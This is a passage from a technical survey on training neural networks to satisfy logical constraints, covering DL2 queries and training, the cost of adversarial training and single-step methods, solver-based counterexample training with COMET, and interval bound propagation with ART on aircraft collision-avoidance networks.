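find   z[32, 32, 3]
where  class(NN(z)) = 9,
       z in [0, 255],
       ‖z - deer‖∞ < 25,
       ‖z - deer‖∞ > 5
init   z = deer
return z - deer
```

The commas mean "and". The variable $z$ is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three values for each pixel. The distance conditions require the largest change to any value to be between 5 and 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search starts from the deer picture, and the query returns the change to the picture instead of the altered picture.

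The condition on the class is shorthand for nine comparisons, one with each other class, that together require the truck's score to be the highest. If the deer's logit is 8, the bird's is 3, the truck's is 2 and all the others are below 2, the loss for this condition is $6 + 1 = 7$. The comparisons express the requirement that the top label be correct, and each of them has a gradient. This answers Casadio and colleagues' objection that a constraint loss can't express that requirement because picking the top label isn't differentiable.

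To solve a query, DL2 translates the conditions into a loss and minimizes it with L-BFGS-B, a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. Each step is slower, but Fischer and colleagues accept this because a query involves no batch of training samples. L-BFGS-B also enforces upper and lower bounds directly, so the loss can leave them out. In the deer query, the condition that $z$ lies between 0 and 255 stands for 6,144 comparisons, two for each of the 3,072 values. Without these, the loss has 11 terms by Fischer and colleagues' count, nine for the class and two for the distances.

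DL2 then expands one of those terms further, replacing the upper limit on the largest change to any value with a separate limit on each of the 3,072 changes. The largest change depends on only one value, so its gradient affects only that value. With separate limits, every value that exceeds its limit gets a gradient.

The search stops when the loss reaches zero or time runs out. If it makes no progress for a while, DL2 restarts it from new random values. By the theorem, an input with zero loss is a solution, which a single run of the network can confirm. If time runs out, the query may have no solution or the search may have missed one.

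### How long queries take

Fischer and colleagues tested 18 query templates on networks for five image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FASHION (clothing), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (large photographs in 1,000 classes). They ran each template with ten choices of networks, classes and images, with a limit of two minutes per run. The table gives the average time in seconds, counting unsuccessful runs as 120. Brackets show the number of successful runs where there were fewer than ten.

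| Template | MNIST | FASHION | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the network on an image, with no search | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2. Any input of a chosen class | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 5.71 |
| 3. The same, with valid pixels | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 9.58 |
| 4. As 3, with probability above 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 18.81 |
| 5. As 2, starting from a given image | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 2.95 |
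| 6. As 5, with valid pixels and a limit on the distance | 6.38 | 1.76 | 6.59 | 40.94 (9) | 109.20 (1) |
| 7. As 5, with valid pixels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 8.30 |
| 8. As 5, changing only part of the image | 1.39 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 12.52 (9) | 11.83 |
| 9. As 7, with probability above 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 8.75 |
| 10. As 9, with the image's known class below 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 12.71 (9) | 10.21 |
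| 11. As 10, with a limit on the distance | 13.57 (9) | 6.32 | 5.58 | 33.18 (9) | 109.22 (1) |
| 12. Two networks disagree | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 20.52 |
| 13. They disagree within a distance of a given image | 7.23 | 2.33 | 7.04 | 55.68 (8) | 120.00 (0) |
| 14. They disagree confidently, with a condition from a third network | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.92 | 1.93 | – |
| 15. They disagree on the output of an image generator | 3.17 | 34.53 (8) | 11.15 | 91.90 (4) | – |
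| 16. They disagree after a change to part of an image | 13.95 (9) | 0.52 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 18.39 |
| 17. They disagree, with the first confident | 0.63 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 1.67 | 47.43 (9) |
| 18. They disagree, with both confident | 0.71 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 33.69 |

Of the 880 runs, 835 succeeded, including the 50 that involved no search. Templates 6, 11 and 13, the only ones that limit the distance from a given image, accounted for 33 of the 45 failures. On ImageNet, 2 of the 30 runs with these templates succeeded, compared with 129 of the 130 runs with the others.

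Fischer and colleagues say it is unknown whether the unsolved queries have solutions. Many probably do, since ordinary image classifiers usually have adversarial examples very close to any given image, although this depends on the distances allowed. The search more likely failed because the loss has so many terms. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit on the distance expands into 150,528 comparisons.

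Fischer and colleagues also measured how the running time grows. The number of variables had little effect. A query for a list of numbers whose sum lies between 1,000 and 1,001 took under 0.01 seconds for up to 8,192 numbers. For longer lists, the time grew in proportion to their length.

The number of conditions mattered much more. DL2 searched for a change to an image of a nine that would make the network assign it another label, and the change had to increase from left to right along some of the image's rows. Each row adds 27 comparisons. The search took 0.02 seconds on average with no such rows, 1.24 seconds with one and 101 seconds with all 28. When the change also had to increase down all 28 columns, for 1,512 comparisons in total, DL2 solved the query for only one of the nine target labels within five minutes.

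## What DL2 gained and how long training took

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2's training on image classifiers under four kinds of constraint. Three of the four have a training-set version, with an average-case penalty, and a global version, which needs a search. They trained the networks for 200 passes through MNIST, FASHION or CIFAR-10, either with the ordinary loss alone or with the constraint's penalty added.

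- Robustness: in the training-set version, if two training images are close together, the network's output probabilities for them must be similar. In the searched version, the correct label must keep a high probability when no pixel changes by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Lipschitz: the distance between the logits of two images must be less than a constant $L$ times the distance between the images. The searched version requires the same of all pairs of images near the original two.
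- Class similarity (CIFAR-10 only): the rule that a car must score higher for truck than for dog, plus four similar ones for deer, planes, dogs and cats.
- Segment (searched only): for a point on the line between two nearby images with different labels, the output probabilities must be close to the corresponding mixture of the probabilities for the two images.

The table gives prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy in percent, without and with the penalty.

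| Constraint | MNIST: prediction | Constraint | FASHION: prediction | Constraint | CIFAR-10: prediction | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, training set | 99.57 → 98.26 | 97.90 → 99.41 | 92.33 → 88.13 | 94.50 → 98.36 | 92.11 → 89.46 | 91.39 → 95.46 |
| Robustness, searched | 99.56 → 99.60 | 0.00 → 99.96 | 92.56 → 92.93 | 0.00 → 99.91 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 0.00 → 99.95 |
| Lipschitz, training set | 99.54 → 97.90 | 9.65 → 99.90 | 92.66 → 89.08 | 5.62 → 99.78 | 91.39 → 90.57 | 5.00 → 99.41 |
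| Lipschitz, searched | 99.62 → 99.56 | 0.00 → 100.00 | 92.79 → 81.10 | 0.00 → 98.64 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 0.00 → 99.55 |
| Class similarity, training set | – | – | – | – | 91.69 → 91.91 | 93.67 → 99.68 |
| Class similarity, searched | – | – | – | – | 91.89 → 88.99 | 50.47 → 99.42 |
| Segment, searched | 98.27 → 97.60 | 17.58 → 42.19 | 88.58 → 87.77 | 21.24 → 53.16 | – | – |

An ordinary MNIST network satisfied the training-set form of robustness in 97.90% of cases but never satisfied the searched form. Training with the search raised the rate for the searched form to 99.96% and left prediction accuracy unchanged. The training-set versions of the constraints had less room to improve. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, note that the Lipschitz constraint was the only one of these where DL2 made a large difference.

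Only five of the ten classes have a condition in the class-similarity constraint, so half of the test photographs satisfy it whatever the network does. If the score counts those photographs, the searched baseline of 50.47% means that the ordinary network met the condition on only about 1% of the photographs to which it applied. By the same calculation, the training-set baseline of 93.67% corresponds to about 87%.

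### What the scores can and cannot show

The training-set and searched versions of a constraint usually differ in more than the search. For robustness, the training-set version limits how much the outputs for two images may differ, while the searched version sets a minimum probability for the correct label. The class-similarity versions require different margins between the two scores, 0.01 and 1.0. For Lipschitz, $L$ is 1.0 in the training-set version and 0.1 on MNIST and 0.3 on FASHION in the searched version. Only the CIFAR-10 Lipschitz pair uses the same constant in both versions, and its baselines are 5.00% and 0.00%. A gap between 97.90% and 0.00% therefore doesn't measure how many violations a search finds that sampling misses.

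The robustness scores obtained by search are also too high to be true. The constraint covers the unaltered photograph, and Casadio and colleagues read its threshold as a probability of 0.52. On that reading, the constraint fails whenever the network mislabels the photograph, because the correct label's probability is then below one half. Constraint accuracy should therefore never exceed prediction accuracy on the same images, but on CIFAR-10 constraint accuracy is 99.95% and prediction accuracy is 92.18%. The score is probably based only on whether the constraint holds at the point the search returns, which would make it an upper limit on the true share of images that satisfy the constraint.

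The size of the permitted change also makes 99.95% implausible. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow each pixel to change by up to 8/255, about a tenth of 0.3. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the most robust of more than 20 training methods classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly under strong attacks of that smaller size.

The changes in prediction accuracy are easier to trust because they don't depend on the search. The largest loss was on FASHION, where the searched Lipschitz constraint cut accuracy from 92.79% to 81.10%. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, two images can be at most 28 apart, so $L = 0.3$ keeps their logits within 8.4 of each other. The limit on MNIST was stricter, at 2.8, but accuracy barely changed, perhaps because digits are easier to tell apart than clothes.

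Penalties without a search also reduced accuracy. On FASHION, training-set robustness lowered it from 92.33% to 88.13%, while searched robustness raised it slightly. The drop probably occurs because the training-set version conflicts with the labels when two different garments are close enough for the constraint to apply. It then penalizes the network for being confident about both. The searched version rewards confidence in the correct label, as the ordinary loss does.

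### What a fair comparison would need

To measure what the search adds, an experiment would have to keep the constraint, the input region and the translation into a loss fixed, and change only how training picks the points. The 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues makes this easy to set up because its objective treats the loss and the region as separate choices. Replacing the maximum over the region with an average over random points gives the sampled penalty. A third version could use the worst of several random points, to test whether the gradient helps or trying many points is enough.

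The searched and sampled penalties each need their own weight. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights for each of their logics. The results rose and fell irregularly, and a poorly chosen weight could make a weak logic look better than a strong one. A comparison that tuned the weight for the searched penalty and reused it for the sampled one would favour the search.

The test should then check every trained network at random points and with a stronger search than the one used in training. The rest of the design can follow Pan and Yao, who gave all methods the same network, schedule and data, ran each with three random seeds, and chose the final version of each network on images held out from training. Fischer and colleagues instead reported whichever of the last 25 training passes had the highest product of prediction and constraint accuracy, which tends to inflate the scores.

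### Two results without a search

Fischer and colleagues also used DL2 where labels were scarce or absent, with an average-case penalty in both cases. On CIFAR-100, they gave the network labels for 20% of the training set and applied the constraint on class groups, such as people, to another 60% without labels. Prediction accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%, and constraint accuracy from 74.80% to 90.85%.

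The second task was to predict the shortest distance from one node of a graph to each of the others. The network trained on 300 graphs of 15 nodes each, without the correct distances. It learned only from a constraint describing shortest distances: the starting node is at distance 0, neighbours' distances differ by at most 1, and distances grow in steps of 1 along edges. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct distances and 0.668 for always guessing 1. A graph has finitely many nodes and edges, so the loss can include every condition and no search is needed.

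### The cost of searching

Each step of projected gradient descent needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the input. An ordinary training step also takes one forward and one backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training with $K$ search steps needs roughly $K + 1$ times the computation of ordinary training. DL2 also computes the ordinary loss on the unaltered images, which raises the factor to about $K + 2$.

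The table compares this count with the average time that Fischer and colleagues report for one pass through the data.

| Searched constraint | Dataset | Search steps ($K$) | Ordinary training (s) | DL2 (s) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MNIST | 50 | 14.23 | 866.19 | 61-fold |
| Robustness | FASHION | 50 | 13.90 | 533.41 | 38-fold |
| Robustness | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 40.78 | 418.62 | 10-fold |
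| Lipschitz | MNIST | 50 | 12.20 | 67.79 | 6-fold |
| Lipschitz | FASHION | 50 | 7.58 | 401.40 | 53-fold |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 40.02 | 287.64 | 7-fold |
| Class similarity | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 39.87 | 423.82 | 11-fold |
| Segment | MNIST | 5 | 15.16 | 101.55 | 7-fold |
| Segment | FASHION | 5 | 13.50 | 30.62 | 2-fold |

The rule works well on CIFAR-10, where it predicts slowdowns of about 9, 7 and 12. On the two smaller datasets it gives only the right order of magnitude, partly because the timings are noisy. Ordinary training on MNIST took from 7 to 15 seconds per pass across the experiments. The Lipschitz run on MNIST is a clear exception, because it took a sixth of the time of the FASHION run even though the paper lists 50 steps for both and the two runs used the same network and image size. The MNIST run may have used far fewer steps than listed, in which case its constraint accuracy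 of 100.00% comes from a weaker search.

Fischer and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 10-fold and attribute it to the time spent on projection, the step that moves a point back into the allowed region. That figure fits CIFAR-10 but not the 50-step runs. Projection is also unlikely to explain the slowdown in robustness training, where it only means capping the change to each pixel. Passes through the network take most of the time. For 200 passes through the data, robustness training on MNIST took about 48 hours, compared with 47 minutes without the constraint.

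The training-set constraints made training take 1.6 to 2.5 times as long. For the CIFAR-10 Lipschitz constraints, the only pair with matching constants, a pass through the data took 76 seconds with the average-case penalty and 288 seconds with the search for violations.

### Reusing the gradient

Most of the work on cheaper searches concerns ordinary adversarial training, where the adversary tries to make the network mislabel an image. Shafahi and colleagues observed that the backward pass for the weights can also provide the gradient for the input at almost no extra cost. Their "free" method uses both gradients at once:

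1. Take a batch of images and add the current change $\delta$, which starts at zero.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and compute the gradients with respect to the weights and the input.
3. Move the weights downhill and $\delta$ uphill, and cut off $\delta$ at the allowed size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch, $m$ times in all. Then go on to the next batch, keeping $\delta$ as the starting point.

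The free method trains on each batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of passes through the data by $m$, so the total computation stays the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for adversarial training with a seven-step search. Under a 20-step attack, the free method's network classified 46.8% of images correctly, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step method's. Repeating each batch too many times reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

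Reusing the optimizer's gradient for the adversary works only if both use the same loss. In DL2 they use different losses, and the optimizer's loss is flat wherever the constraint holds. Its gradient is therefore zero at the points where the adversary still needs a gradient to search for a violation.

### Searching with a single step

The other way to save time is to take one search step instead of many. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived the fast gradient sign method, which researchers had considered too weak for training, by starting it from a random point in the allowed region. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the data took 13 seconds with the free method, 25 seconds with a single-step search and 105 seconds with seven steps. The free method makes one forward and one backward pass per batch, so these times are nearly in the ratio 1:2:8, which matches the $K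 + 1$ rule.

The single-step search is sensitive to its starting point and step size. Wong and colleagues tested their networks with a 50-step attack from ten random starts. Networks trained without a random start in the single-step search had an accuracy of 0.00% under this attack. Adding the random start raised accuracy to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step raised it to 46.06%, but a step twice the size of the allowed change reduced it to 0.00% again. Training with a seven-step search and the same speed-ups took 69 minutes instead of 12 and reached 50.69%, although Wong and colleagues describe the single-step search as just as effective as a multi-step search.

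They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly collapses, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training stays high. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a fall in accuracy under the multi-step attack from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. When Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 25 batches, the collapse took about 75 batches, during which accuracy on unaltered images rose. The training loss hardly changed, so minimizing it did not push the network back to its earlier state.

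In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to the fixed size of the step. A single step of constant size reaches only a few points around each image, so the network can lower its loss at those points and stay vulnerable between them. Its accuracy on the attack used in training can then exceed its accuracy on ordinary images. One network they trained with Wong and colleagues' method correctly classified 84% of ordinary images and 92% of images from the single-step attack, but only 0.06% of those from a ten-step attack.

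DL2's robustness scores on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern, with 92.18% on ordinary images and 99.95% at the searched points. The same kind of collapse may have happened, although it is less common with a seven-step search than with a single step. Fischer and colleagues report no test with a longer search, which could have shown whether it did.

### What the cheaper methods lose

Newer single-step methods lose much less than the early ones, though some fail on harder data. The table gives results from Pan and Yao. Accuracy is the percentage of test images classified correctly under AutoAttack, and time is in seconds. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. NuAT and LIET are single-step methods from 2021 and 2025.

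| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Time | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step search | 50.49 | 7,027 | 26.90 | 7,015 | 19.77 | 28,573 |
| Single step, random start | 43.09 | 1,902 | 21.42 | 2,066 | 16.33 | 8,129 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 2,937 | 14.41 | 3,092 | 10.20 | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 2,605 | 26.64 | 2,344 | 19.88 | 11,463 |

LIET comes within half a point of the multi-step search on all three datasets and takes 33% to 40% of the time. NuAT does equally well on CIFAR-10 but loses about half of the accuracy on the other two. The random-start method varies a lot between runs on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

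Teymourian and colleagues found a larger gap. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step method they tested was about two points less accurate than a ten-step search. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, two single-step methods that worked on CIFAR-10 fell below 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while their own method, which adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss, reached 35.54%. Different settings fixed one of the two failing methods on PathMNIST but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points under a ten-step attack. Tuning a single-step method for each dataset uses up some of the time it saves. Where computation isn't limited, Teymourian and colleagues recommend ordinary multi-step training as an alternative to the single-step methods that need more computation.

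*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that, for attacks that change only a few pixels, single-step training came within 2.5% of 20-step training in less than a sixth of the time.

To counter the collapse, Pan keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it when accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images drops by more than eight points. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of collapsed runs for a strong single-step method from two of four to none. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, almost the same as for the multi-step search, in about half the time. The check can miss a collapse, as in one run where accuracy stayed high on the held-out images but collapsed on the test set.

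These comparisons all concern labels, and a logical rule may be harder to search with one step. A single step works best when the loss is nearly linear across the region. DL2 multiplies losses for "or", so the best direction can change during the search, and one step may miss a violation that several smaller steps would find. Simple knowledge-graph rules whose worst case has a closed form need no search.

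## Solvers and proven bounds in place of gradient search

A gradient search can miss a violation no matter how many steps it takes. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from a small digit classifier that seemed robust. They searched for a misclassified version of an image of an eight, changing no pixel by more than 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found none, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

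From about 2018, researchers tried two replacements for the gradient search. One is an exact solver, which either finds a violation or proves that none exists. The other is an upper bound on the violation anywhere in a region, calculated from the network's weights. Training then lowers this bound.

### One small network, three answers

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, use a tiny network that shows how the three methods differ. It decides whether a car should report or ignore an object on its radar. The inputs are the speed $v$ at which the object approaches and its angle $\theta$. The network has two hidden neurons and two output scores:

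$$q_1 = \max(0,\, v + 0.5\theta), \qquad q_2 = \max(0,\, v - \theta)$$
$$y_{\text{report}} = q_1 - q_2, \qquad y_{\text{ignore}} = 0.5\,q_1 + q_2$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, called ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. The rule is that the car must not ignore an object ahead that is stationary or approaching:

$$0 \le v \le 5 \;\wedge\; 0.5 \le \theta \le 2.5 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{report}} > y_{\text{ignore}}$$

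The violation is $y_{\text{ignore}} - y_{\text{report}} = 2q_2 - 0.5q_1$. If $v$ is below $\theta$, the second neuron outputs zero and the violation is $-0.5v - 0.25\theta$, which is negative, so the rule holds. If $v$ is above $\theta$, the violation is $1.5v - 2.25\theta$, which reaches 6.375 at $v = 5$, $\theta = 0.5$.

A gradient search that starts at $v = 1$, $\theta = 2$ is in the first part of the region, where the uphill direction is towards smaller $v$ and $\theta$. The search therefore ends at $v = 0$, $\theta = 0.5$ with a value of −0.125 and finds no violation. It fails in the same way from 30% of the region. A few random restarts would solve the problem here, but ten were not enough for the image of the eight.

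Like the calculation above, an exact solver splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. Within each case everything is linear, so the solver can find the maximum exactly. But every ReLU can double the number of cases.

### Monotonicity as a rule on two inputs

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, used a solver to train networks whose output should never fall when a certain input rises. For example, a predicted house price should not fall as the number of rooms rises, all else being equal. For a network $f$ and input feature $i$, the rule is

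$$x_i \le x'_i \;\wedge\; x_k = x'_k \text{ for all } k \ne i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

A counterexample is a pair of inputs that satisfies the rule's body but has $f(x) > f(x')$. If the rule covers several features, checking each one separately is enough.

Their tool, COMET, uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and numerical conditions. Each weighted sum in the network is already a linear equation. A ReLU with input $a$ and output $z$ becomes two conditions: if $a > 0$ then $z = a$, and if $a \le 0$ then $z = 0$. The solver receives these conditions along with those for a counterexample. Such problems are decidable, so given enough time the solver will find a counterexample if one exists. An extended version of the solver finds the largest violation.

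Searching for the worst pair of inputs requires two copies of the network, one for each input. For a network with three layers of 12 neurons, the search took 48.29 minutes for a single feature. COMET therefore fixes one input at a training point and varies only the features the rule covers, which takes seconds. Sivaraman and colleagues add that an arbitrary pair might not resemble real data.

For each training point, COMET finds two counterexamples, if they exist. One has a lower feature value and the highest output, and the other has a higher feature value and the lowest output. Suppose a network predicts house prices of 200, 320, 300, 280 and 400 (in thousands) for one to five rooms. For the three-room house, the counterexamples are the two-room house at 320 and the four-room house at 280.

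COMET adds the counterexamples to the training data with labels instead of using an inconsistency loss. For numerical predictions, it labels all three houses with the average of their three outputs, here 300. For classification, it gives the counterexamples the training point's label. The network then trains on the enlarged data, and the search runs again. The averaged label is cruder than a penalty because it trains the network toward equal prices, though the rule also allows rising ones.

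### What the envelope adds

Training this way reduced the number of test points with a counterexample by 62% on average but rarely to zero. COMET obtains its guarantee when it makes a prediction, by replacing the network's output with the upper envelope:

$$f^u(x) = \max\{f(x') : x'_i \le x_i \text{ for the monotone features, and } x' = x \text{ elsewhere}\}$$

For the five houses, the upper envelope is 200, 320, 320, 320 and 400. Raising a monotone feature only adds candidates, so the maximum can't fall. A lower envelope, which takes the minimum over higher feature values, works the same way. With several monotone features, the solver has to search over all of them jointly, because combining separate searches can break monotonicity.

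The guarantee depends on finding the exact maximum. If a gradient search found the maximum for the three-room house but missed it for the four-room house, the four-room house could still get the lower prediction.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested COMET on four small datasets. Two involve predicting a number. In Auto MPG, fuel economy should fall with weight, engine displacement and horsepower. In Boston Housing, house prices should rise with the number of rooms and fall with crime. The table gives the mean squared error on test data. Min-max networks and deep lattice networks are monotone by construction.

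| Data and monotone features | Plain network | Counterexample training | Envelope only | Training and envelope | Min-max network | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG: weight | 9.33 | 9.04 | 9.19 | 8.92 | 9.91 | 16.77 |
| Auto MPG: weight, displacement | 9.33 | 8.86 | 9.63 | 8.89 | 11.60 | 16.56 |
| Boston: rooms | 14.37 | 12.24 | 14.19 | 11.54 | 30.88 | 15.93 |
| Boston: crime | 14.37 | 11.66 | 14.02 | 11.07 | 25.89 | 12.06 |

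The guarantee caused little or no loss of accuracy, and on Boston Housing the error fell by about a fifth. The gains on Auto MPG could be noise, since there were only three data splits and the standard deviations were 2 to 3.4. Accuracy changed by at most two points on the heart disease and income prediction datasets. But when Sivaraman and colleagues enforced the rule as strictly as possible, by choosing the network with the fewest counterexamples, its envelope had a higher error than the plain network's envelope.

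The experiments did not compare the solver with sampled or gradient-searched counterexamples. With a single monotone feature, the search runs along a line, so a fine grid would probably find almost the same points. The lower error is therefore weak evidence that exact search works better, and the main benefit of the solver is the guarantee.

Obtaining that guarantee takes a few seconds per prediction for networks with 12 to 16 neurons per layer, and longer for larger ones. Some architectures avoid the search. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves that one type of layer is monotone for every permitted setting of its parameters, so it stays monotone throughout training. This approach needs a new construction for each kind of rule.

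### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. For the radar network, the input ranges are $v \in [0, 5]$ and $\theta \in [0.5, 2.5]$. The highest value of a weighted sum uses the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. The lowest value uses the opposite ends.

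1. The sum $v + 0.5\theta$ lies between $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$ and $5 + 1.25 = 6.25$.
2. The sum $v - \theta$ lies between $0 - 2.5 = -2.5$ and $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$.
3. ReLU raises negative ends to zero, so $q_1 \in [0.25, 6.25]$ and $q_2 \in [0, 4.5]$.
4. The score for "report", $q_1 - q_2$, is at least $0.25 - 4.5 = -4.25$.
5. The score for "ignore", $0.5q_1 + q_2$, is at most $3.125 + 4.5 = 7.625$.

The violation therefore can't exceed $7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875$, while the true maximum is 6.375. The bound is too high because it treats the neurons as independent. The bound for "report" combines $q_1 = 0.25$, which requires $v = 0$, with $q_2 = 4.5$, which requires $v = 5$.

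There are two ways to tighten the bound. Gowal and colleagues bound the difference directly from the last hidden layer, without using the ranges of the outputs. Here, $2q_2 - 0.5q_1$ is at most $9 - 0.125 = 8.875$. Lin and colleagues split the input region. Halving the ranges of $v$ and $\theta$ gives four smaller regions, with bounds from 3.125 to 9.125.

For a whole layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, Gowal and colleagues compute the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of every range at once:

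$$\mu_{\text{new}} = W\mu + b, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = |W|\,r$$

### From the bound to a penalty

The penalty is $\max(0, \text{bound})$. Each step in computing the bound has a gradient with respect to the weights, so training can lower it like any other loss. A gradient search may miss the worst violation and find only a smaller one, but the bound is never below the true worst violation, so the rule holds throughout the region once the bound falls below zero.

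For image classifiers, Gowal and colleagues give the correct label its lowest possible logit and every other label its highest. If $\hat z$ stands for these worst-case logits and $z$ for the ordinary ones, the loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and no permitted change to the image, then gradually lowers $\kappa$ to one half and raises the permitted change to its full size. Without this gradual increase, the bounds are too loose at first for training to work well.

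The network adapts to the crude bound during training. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the intervals alone gave an upper bound of 8.21% on the error under the worst permitted change, and an exact solver lowered this bound to 8.05%. On a small network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with interval training, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for training with a seven-step PGD search.

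Interval training can greatly reduce accuracy, however. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the error on unaltered images was 48.84% with ordinary training, 51.52% with PGD training and 84.04% with interval training. When an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255, the error rose to 70.03% for the PGD-trained network and 90.88% for the interval-trained one. The interval-trained network's error was proven to be at most 93.87% under any such changes.

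*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that interval bounds still give the best results for this kind of training, but that the resulting networks generally do far worse on unaltered data. Two of the strongest methods combine interval bounds with a gradient search (PGD). MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the bound and the loss at the point PGD finds. SABR uses PGD to choose a small box inside the region and bounds the loss only over that box. Because SABR's training loss doesn't bound the loss over the whole region, a verifier has to check the finished network. Kaulen and colleagues also found that much of the progress reported for newer methods shrank under careful tuning.

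### ART and the aircraft networks

Gowal and colleagues trained on small neighbourhoods of individual images. ART, short for Abstraction Refinement-guided Training, applies bounds to rules over large input regions. Each rule consists of a range for every input and a logical formula about the outputs. The penalty for "and" is the maximum of the parts' penalties, and for "or" it is the minimum. Training keeps a list of regions that together cover the rule's body, and repeats these steps:

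1. Compute a bound on the violation in every region and add up the penalties.
2. Stop if the sum is zero and the error on the data is low enough.
3. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the penalties plus the data loss.
4. Halve the regions with the largest penalties, choosing the input whose range seems to matter most.

In the radar example, the penalty reached zero after 11 steps, with the input space split into 76 regions.

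The main test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, five possible advisories and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Under one of the ten rules, the network must advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Earlier verification had found violations in 36 of the networks and none in the other nine.

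The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 random inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, and labelled them with the original networks' outputs. The accuracy in the table therefore measures agreement with the original network.

| Networks | Region splitting | Proved safe | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% |
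| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% |
| 9 safe | No | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% |

With splitting, every network had a proof, and training took 69 seconds on average. For the unsafe networks, some disagreement with the original may be an improvement, since the original broke the rules. The nine safe networks give a fairer measure of unwanted changes, which affected close to 4% of decisions.

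Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the networks either on counterexamples from an exact verifier or on points sampled from the rules' input regions. Both methods left most of the rules unproved or broken, and could greatly reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues stopped the counterexample runs after 20 passes without improvement and don't say how often they replaced old counterexamples with new ones, so an improved training loop might do better.

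ART did less well on a second task, predicting whether two vehicles will collide. It proved 481 of 500 rules, up from 328 for the original network, but accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%.

### Proof, cost and accuracy

| | Gradient search | Exact solver | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a violation of zero a proof? | No | Yes, for the inputs searched | Yes, for the regions covered |
| Is a positive violation always real? | Yes | Yes | No |
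| Cost as the network grows | In step with the cost of running it | Can double with each ReLU | In step with the cost of running it, times the number of regions |
| Accuracy lost in the tests above | 2.7 points on ImageNet | None on COMET's small datasets | 35 points on ImageNet, about 4 on ACAS Xu |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The ImageNet figures do share a task, and there, requiring a proof lowered accuracy considerably.

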